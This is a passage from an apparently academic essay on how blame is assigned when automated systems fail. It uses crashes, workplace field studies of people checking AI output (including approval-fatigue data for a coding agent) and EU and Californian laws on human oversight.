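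Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, about 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Carro and Lagnado also list studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human.

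Differences between the stories explain much of the disagreement. When a story clearly shows that one party made the bad choice, people mostly blame that party, even if it is a machine. When both failed, or nobody can tell who did, people tend to blame the human more than the machine.

### What ratings can prove

Some philosophers, including Noh, use findings like these to support the idea that humans and AI share responsibility. But a robot is not blameworthy just because many people blame it. Stuart and Kneer accept that their results cannot settle whether machines can be to blame, but they give other reasons for doing such research. One is that a widespread habit of blaming machines, even a mistaken one, would eventually gain moral and legal significance.

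*Rethinking personhood and agency* separates what people do attribute to AI from what they should, and ratings measure only the first. It would be wrong to conclude from ratings alone that a passenger who did none of the driving bears considerable responsibility for a pedestrian's death, or that a user loses almost half of his guilt as soon as someone explains that his AI has two components.

People can be wrong about who is responsible even if responsibility is a social practice, as Strawson thought. Grammar is also a social practice, and people still make grammatical mistakes. A participant who learned that her answer depended on the number of boxes in a description of the software would probably want to change it.

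Blame ratings are better evidence of what people will do. Researchers can use them to predict which excuses will work and whom a jury might be inclined to punish, but they have to check those predictions against real accidents.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the human operator nearest to it often takes the blame, despite having barely controlled the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

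One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off, as its designers intended. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little training to do. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. They also found that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action.

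*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, quotes Elish's explanation of why the pilots appeared to be at fault. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to call faulty. The paper finds the same pattern in accounts of Chernobyl that focus on the plant's operators.

The term "moral crumple zone" is easy to overuse. The pilot who held the nose up made a terrible mistake, and an operator can be blamed for other people's failures while still deserving some blame herself. Whether the term fits depends on how much blame the operator received relative to the control she had, compared with everyone else involved.

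### Tempe: one driver and a company

In the Uber crash that Coeckelbergh discusses, a test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down at her phone.

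The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings.

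The software detected that a collision was imminent just over a second before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

Uber had also weakened the human safeguard. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked whether they were watching the road.

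The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. The board also recommended that NHTSA, the federal regulator of car safety, require companies to submit a safety assessment of experimental driving systems they wanted to test on public roads (NHTSA, 2020).

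In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

| Who | What they could have done | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road and braked | Guilty plea and three years' probation |
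| Uber | Kept the second driver, left Volvo's braking on, prepared the software for people who cross anywhere, checked the footage | No criminal charges, a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and a suspension of its tests in Arizona |
| Arizona | Demanded a safety plan before allowing the tests | Criticism from the NTSB |

*Unsafe at any AUC* treats Vasquez as a moral crumple zone, which is only partly right, because she had more control than a passenger. Watching the road was almost her whole job, nobody forced her to look at the phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, she had guidance control over where she looked.

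Vasquez may have received roughly the blame she deserved, but that is much harder to believe of Uber. She could only have prevented this particular death, whereas Uber could have made such deaths less likely every time one of its cars went out. Like the driver who hit the parked fire engine, she had become a monitor, and a company that leaves one person alone with that task and rarely checks on her should expect her attention to fail eventually.

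The NTSB's report is valuable partly because the board's job is to explain accidents and prevent more of them, not to decide guilt. American law bars its reports from being used as evidence in suits for damages. Uber had to explain its decisions to the board and describe what it had changed. According to Fortune, Uber said its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Having to explain itself in this way comes close to the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues want from people who deploy AI, although it requires a public agency to ask the questions.

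### Key Largo: the jury and the carmaker

The civil case *Benavides v. Tesla* is a more direct test of the prediction that juries would be lenient with carmakers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. He hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

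McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. The law firm WSHB describes this as the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

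The percentages resemble the ratings in Awad and colleagues' study. Participants gave 73 points to a human who was supposed to be watching and 57 to the machine that was steering, so the human received 56% of the total. The comparison is rough because participants were not dividing a fixed amount, but the jury, if anything, judged the driver more harshly, at 67%.

The punitive damages fit the prediction badly, because jurors who wanted to spare the manufacturer would hardly have set them at more than four times its share of the losses. But one large verdict does not refute the prediction, since two Californian juries had found in Tesla's favour in Autopilot cases in 2023.

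Unlike the participants in the experiments, the Miami jurors had weeks of evidence about the company. According to the news site Electrek, the verdict matters mainly because the jury saw internal Tesla material and could examine how the company had marketed Autopilot. Someone who reads one paragraph about a crash can imagine a careless driver more easily than a meeting where managers decide which roads a product should work on.

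Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, and the company took the case to a federal appeals court. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla in the appeal, told the court that the punitive damages had no legal basis. It pointed out that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible, and argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible. A business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing in part that it would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in early August.

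The driver McGee's larger share of the responsibility is a weak argument against punitive damages, because they depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved. A bar that keeps serving a man who is about to drive home can deserve punishment even though he is the one who crashes. The foundation may still be right that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough for punitive damages, but it has to show this from what Tesla did.

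McGee could have prevented the crash just by leaving the phone on the floor. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers more closely, and either change would have applied to every car it sold. The jury divided responsibility according to how much each contributed to this one crash, while the punitive damages come closer to reflecting how many crashes each could have prevented.

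### Who is on the list

In both car crashes, the driver received the largest share of formal blame, as the experiments would predict. Carro and Lagnado's study may also explain why the companies fared so differently, since participants blamed the user less when the story mentioned a careless developer. The Miami jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and a company, whereas the driver was the only defendant by the time the Tempe case came before a judge.

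Some of this difference comes from the law rather than psychology. Convicting a company of a crime is usually harder than winning damages from it, and the prosecutor who cleared Uber may simply have applied the rules correctly. A questionnaire cannot capture this because participants do not have to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt.

Three famous accidents can't show how often operators suffer for decisions that others made. That would take a large set of accidents chosen without regard to who was blamed. Writers on responsibility discuss these three because people disagreed about the blame, and both car crashes involved a driver with a phone, which made the driver unusually easy to blame. Crashes after which a manufacturer paid quietly rarely become examples.

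In the meantime, it helps to ask whose decisions are recorded. At the dam, the computer stores the operator's name and the minute she accepted the schedule. The meeting where managers chose the program's goal may have left only a calendar entry, and leaving the fish out of that goal required no signature. An investigator who starts with the log will find the operator first. The case may also never reach an investigator, because salmon cannot sue as Benavides's family and Angulo could.

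## Observation of people working with AI systems

Most working days with AI end without an accident, so no investigator examines them. Researchers who want to know what people do on those days have to watch or interview the workers, or go through the records that their software keeps. These studies lack the control of an experiment because the workers and their software usually differ in many ways at once, but they show people handling real cases, among their colleagues and with an incentive to finish on time.

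### A hotline and a job centre

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener decides whether each report needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a program that scored each report from 1 to 20. The score reflected how likely a child in the family was to go into care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of care was very high, the program marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener who wanted to drop it needed a supervisor's approval.

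Some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zero, so it displayed scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen.

Screeners investigated 66% of the reports that the program marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference is modest, and 57% is still above the overall rate of about 45%. They were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and only 15% of the second, so the screeners had evidently noticed a real difference between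 the two groups.

They had given the program some weight. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory mark, up from 58%, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed the same.

From 2014, clerks in Poland's job centres asked each unemployed person 24 questions and typed the answers into a computer, which assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Clerks were allowed to change the profile, but according to official figures they did so in 0.58% of cases. Observers blamed a lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say, and a belief that the computer was objective. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the digital rights group Panoptykon,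 describes the system. The government abandoned it in 2019.

| | Allegheny hotline | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The call, and the family's records with the correct figures | The person across the desk, and the answers to a fixed list of questions |
| Time | Enough to look through the records | Too little to think about the profile |
| Authority | Could decide most reports alone | Could change the profile |
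| Cost of disagreeing | A supervisor's approval, for mandatory marks only | Possible trouble with a supervisor |

The clerks formally had as much authority as the screeners and, unlike the screeners, met the people they were classifying. The clearest difference between the two groups is time. The supervisor's role may matter too, because a screener who got approval to drop a report shared the decision with a supervisor, while a clerk who changed a profile decided alone.

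The two rates are not directly comparable. The Allegheny figures come from reports with a known fault, and nobody knows how many Polish profiles were wrong. The official figure also counts only open disagreement. A clerk who thought a profile unfair could have worded an answer differently without leaving any record of it. The two services differ in many other ways, including what happens if the worker makes a mistake, so two cases can't establish which difference mattered most.

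Like the clerks, the operator in the invented dam case had the authority to reject the schedule, but unlike the screeners, the operator had no second source of information. The screeners had records and also heard from someone worried about a child, whereas the utility would get a call about the salmon only if someone happened to be on the gravel banks at dawn.

### Twice as much code to check

The best current records of people checking AI's work come from software companies, where developers adopted AI early and their tools log almost everything. A developer who wants to change a company's code submits the change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before the change is added.

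In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told the engineers to use AI to double their number of completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review, and they were longer than before.

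| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI program reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

A reviewer at this company could see every line, ask for changes and refuse to approve, but she lacked time. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

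Approving a pull request without comment does not prove that the reviewer was careless. A two-line correction may need no comment, and reviewers approved half of all pull requests without one even before the company set its target. He and colleagues also found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. But they had no records of breakdowns or of defects that take months to appear, so they could rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in quality. They also cannot attribute the whole increase in output to AI. Their cautious estimate is that using it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, with the rest due to other changes at the company.

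If a serious defect gets through, the log will contain the name of the reviewer who clicked "approve", but not the fact that the target counted finished pull requests whether or not anybody had read them. The reviewer could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a workload that somebody else set. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes may go in without a human reading them. This would also make somebody answerable for the unread code.

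Open-source projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

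Reviewers can reject a pull request more easily than they can refuse to work with AI at all. He et al. mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not adopted AI tools, and that the e-commerce company Shopify set effective use of AI as a basic expectation for all staff. At the company they studied, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never used the tools, but some of them may have left before the tools were introduced, so this is weak evidence that developers were free to refuse.

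### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. For a long time, it asked the user before every action by default. Under that setting, the user has to decide whether to allow an action many times an hour. Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code.

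Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

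Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The technology news site The Decoder read the same figures more skeptically, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since experienced users interrupt almost twice as often as beginners but still leave more than nine turns in ten alone. The data don't show whether they were watching during those turns. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who distrust the agent are unlikely to reach their 750th session.

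Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed her mind. Doubt about whether the task should be done at all was not among the common reasons, though someone with that doubt might not have started it. Claude classified the reasons because privacy rules prevented people from reading the sessions.

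In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would, by default, stop asking most subscribers for permission before every action. A second program would instead check each action and block the dangerous ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). One argument for the change was that users approved 97% of requests for permission. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

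The checking program blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The tired testers caught only 6 of the commands that it let through. The program and testers together would therefore have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers may be more careful with code they care about. The company also has an interest in the result. It sells the agent, which can do more work with fewer interruptions, and it advertises in the same announcement that teams using the new setting complete about 25% more pull requests. On the other hand, the company is admitting that a safeguard it had relied on barely worked, and the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from people who click the same button repeatedly. Doctors behaved similarly with prescribing software long before language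 models. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts.

More encouragingly, the announcement reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. Someone who sees only the next command can judge whether it looks dangerous, but seeing the plan lets them object that it solves the wrong problem. This fits the proposal by Baum and colleagues that people should control an agent mainly through its purposes and limits, and only occasionally through single actions. Some rejected plans may have needed only a small correction, so the 39% is not a count of moral objections.

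The new setting lets users write rules about what the agent must never do. It also changes who is answerable for a deleted database. A user who approved the deletion had at least a chance to stop it. If the checking program lets the deletion through, the user contributed by leaving the standard setting on, and the company by choosing that setting and building the program. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. That advice is sensible only if approval requests become rare enough for people to notice them.

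### Skills that fade

The Allegheny screeners could correct the program partly because they had learned the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners who started later would do as well. A 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues suggests that even experienced people may lose their skill.

In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

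Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the markings become less attentive when the markings are missing. This is a reasonable guess, but three months is a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to acquire. The centres were also much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and hurried doctors miss things with or without AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had managed alone a few months earlier. The patients may have changed, or the workload may have lowered the detection rate, but a before-and-after study can't separate these causes.

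If the loss is real, it undermines oversight, and the person affected can't easily see it. A doctor working without AI sees the same picture on the screen as before and can examine it as slowly as she likes, but she notices less in it and has no way of telling. A hospital can detect the loss by scheduling some examinations without AI and tracking the results. It would be unfair to leave that to the doctor, who did not decide how many patients to put on her list.

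### Designing the job of an overseer

Supervising an AI system is a job, and people do it badly when it is boring. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with experience of grading students' work to oversee an AI grader. The participants had 20 minutes to check its marks on two exercises, each with 41 answers.

Most participants started grading all the answers again. They soon realised that they didn't have enough time and that regrading everything made the AI pointless. One explained that they had done it out of habit because the page looked like an exam. Several felt useless, bored or frustrated. One participant looked for marks that were too generous, which seemed efficient, but then felt guilty because her corrections only ever took points away from students. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly,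 and enjoyed the task more.

The participants then designed a better screen. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged people to go through the answers one by one. One group separated finding mistakes from fixing them. Others wanted the program to list its least certain answers first. These changes are easy to make and would help overseers find mistakes as well as improve morale, since people are more likely to find something when they know what they are looking for. However, what people did in twenty minutes in a workshop may not apply to daily work.

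In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides their usual teaching, the tutors supervised an AI learning assistant that talked to 159 students. Each week they read at least five anonymous conversations and wrote comments on how the assistant had behaved.

The tutors had plenty of freedom in how and when they did this, and the workload was manageable, but they disliked the work. One objected that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The conversations were repetitive, reading them gave the tutors little sense of connection with the students, and above all the tutors couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. For most of the term the comments made none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students.

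In the ninth week the researchers gave the tutors a new screen that let them choose which conversations to read, share odd ones with each other, and write to students directly. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to change the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and less obvious hints. The tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, but they still doubted that their comments mattered, and all but one rated their sense of connection to other people the same as before or lower. These ratings are weak evidence, since they come from eight tutors near the end of a busy term. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for a missing link between what an overseer reports and what the system does next.

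These tutors could see more than almost anyone else in this section, because they had whole conversations, time to read them and the expertise to judge them. But they had little power to change what students received. By the time a tutor read a bad explanation, the student had usually moved on, and until the ninth week the next student could get the same one. An employer who sets up oversight like this can truthfully report that qualified people review the system every week, even though those people can do little about the problems they find.

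The tutors also found that nobody had told them what a good answer was. One said it was very difficult to find the right balance, and another saw a problem in one conversation and its opposite in the next. At first they treated this as personal opinion. By the end of the term they wanted a common standard, and one tutor suggested that tutors and students meet to discuss how the assistant ought to behave. The tutors had come to question the assistant's aims without being asked to, after three months of reading what it wrote.

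## Laws and company rules that assign responsibility to people

The tutors could judge everything the assistant wrote, but they needed a lecturer's permission to change it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to give overseers legal powers. The laws differ in who must answer for a system and what that person can do about it. Lawmakers also give different reasons for wanting a person involved, which matters because critics of human-centred AI suspect that the reason is a belief in human superiority.

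### The five powers in Article 14

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to hire people and banks use to assess credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the rules as of 27 July 2026 require the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

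The provider must give overseers five powers, here applied to the invented dam.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it would mean for the dam operator |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | She would learn that the program has no data about fish |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She would get a warning that people tend to accept whatever the program suggests |
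| Interpret the output correctly | She would know what the megawatts on her screen leave out |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She could reject the schedule, as she already can |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She could freeze the gates, provided that somebody had worked out which position was safe |

The last power is harder to provide than it looks. If stopping the program closes the gates at once, the flow drops suddenly and the fish are still stranded.

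Providers must give overseers these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a company can argue that its system does not need all of them. None of the five lets the overseer change the system's purpose, so if she refuses tonight's schedule, the program will still generate tomorrow's for the same purpose.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception can remove the second check where errors may harm innocent people most.

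The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duty under *Article 26* to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers and deployers that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act imposes no duty on the overseer, which is fair to her, but her employer can still blame her. A log showing that she had all five powers and used none would help to make her a moral crumple zone. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but Article 14 does not protect an overseer whose manager thinks she rejects too many schedules.

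These rules might not apply to the dam's program at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but a program that schedules water releases for profit is probably not a safety component.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act shortly before then. They will now apply to these systems, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS.

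### A duty to enable awareness

The second power in the table is unusual because it refers to a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name one. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the drafting history to explain why.

The EU AI Act can be read as requiring only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, not that anyone reduces it. A provider could then try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, but this is unlikely to achieve much, since even a twenty-hour course did not fully protect physicians in Pakistan from the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They argue that a provider does not meet this requirement if it never checks whether its warnings work.

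Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on too few companies. Article 14 addresses only the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, but how readily people defer to a machine also depends on the workload, the training and the choice of staff, which the deployer controls. They would close this gap by interpreting "training" and "support" in Article 26 to include measures against automation bias.

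Proving a breach would be difficult in either case. An overseer who approves one bad recommendation may have been biased, tired or mistaken, so a court would need to see many of her decisions. Experts could check the times in the log, since an overseer who approves a file every four seconds is not reading the files. But people often disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider says its hiring software is fair if every group's success rate is at least 80% of the best group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test by a single candidate. The overseer might still reasonably consider the result fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the provider's percentage.

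Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, instead of singling out one bias. The standards would then cover other biases, such as algorithm aversion, and require companies to keep up with the research. Testing each arrangement on the people who will do the job would be more reliable, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawmakers to find that too expensive to require everywhere.

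Another gap is that providers can exempt some systems that only support human decisions from the high-risk category after assessing their own products. A system can qualify, for instance, if it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But automation bias arises with such systems, so the exemption removes the protection from some of the people who could need it.

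Agentic AI fits Article 14 even less well. Baum and colleagues, including Laux, think writing an agenda in advance arguably satisfies the article too, because it still reduces risk while the system is running. No court has ruled on this yet.

### What "human-centric" adds

The preamble to the Act sounds anthropocentric. *Recital 6* calls AI a tool for people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", and *Recital 8* promotes a "European human-centric approach". Battaglia thinks the European approach to AI ethics reaffirms anthropocentrism and largely overlooks the harm people have done in the name of a narrow idea of the human.

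Still, giving a technology a human purpose does not imply that only humans matter. A hospital's ultimate aim is its patients' health, but that does not entitle it to poison animals nearby. *Recital 176* also lists environmental protection among the things the Act should secure.

Article 14 requires oversight because AI systems create risks that other safeguards may miss. A lawmaker could accept that reason without believing that humans matter more than other beings. The anthropocentrism lies in the list of risks, which covers health, safety and fundamental rights. The list does not cover the fish, except perhaps through the brief environmental principle in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Yet the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to the environment. If the dam's program were high-risk, the provider might have to report the dead salmon to the authorities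 even though no overseer was responsible for keeping them alive. Adding "the environment" to the purpose of oversight would fix this without changing the five powers.

Krištofík, in *Law, Technology and Humans*, suggests evaluating the regulation by its own claim to be human-centric. By that standard, its most serious omission is the second check for asylum seekers, rather than the salmon.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

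Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives a right to the person affected by a decision rather than powers to an overseer. People may refuse to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still answer to the person by letting them reach a human being, give their side and contest the result.

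The obvious way to avoid the article is to have an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar case in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and it argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

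The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on the score. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked. The judgment places the duty to explain on whoever can explain the score, which is a better rule than placing it on the last person to handle the file.

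Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. If a bank follows a credit score nearly every time, having an alert, well-trained loan officer with the power to overrule it does not satisfy Article 22.

However, the test can miss a program's influence on human decisions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not draw strongly on their program, but they still absorbed its bias. An applicant rejected in such a case would have trouble showing that an automated decision had taken place.

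The GDPR's preamble explains the article by the risk of errors and discrimination, although it also has a line about data processing serving mankind. The law covers personal data, which animals such as salmon do not have, so it cannot protect them. The rules may change, as proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

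### Fired by software

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" specifies in more detail what the human must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, for example from personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

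Software might recommend firing a warehouse packer because his scanner was idle for forty minutes. A reviewer who talks to his colleagues may learn that he was looking after someone who had fainted. Her finding then binds the employer, a power that Article 14 does not guarantee an overseer. If the employer relies on the software to fire him, it must tell him so, and name a person to contact, in a separate written notice. He can also ask for a description of the data about him that the system used.

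But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. She could open the scanner log, see forty idle minutes and stop there. The law does not define "primarily", but an employer that has used such a system must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the output. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Employers may not retaliate against employees who use their rights under the law or help to enforce it, but it is unclear whether this would protect a reviewer who rejects more recommendations than her manager wants.

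An earlier, much broader version covered hiring and promotion as well as firing, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he objected to "overly broad restrictions" and to notices about even the most innocuous tools.

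Politicians defended the law mainly by pointing to bad decisions. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, told reporters that AI systems are prone to "errors, bias, and misjudgments", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) gives the law's purpose as preventing abuses. Newsom came closest to the language of human-centred AI when he said that California was "putting people at the center", as quoted in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026). He meant workers, and the law protects them from employers, who are also people, so nobody in the debate needed a view about whether humans matter more than other animals.

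### Electronic persons

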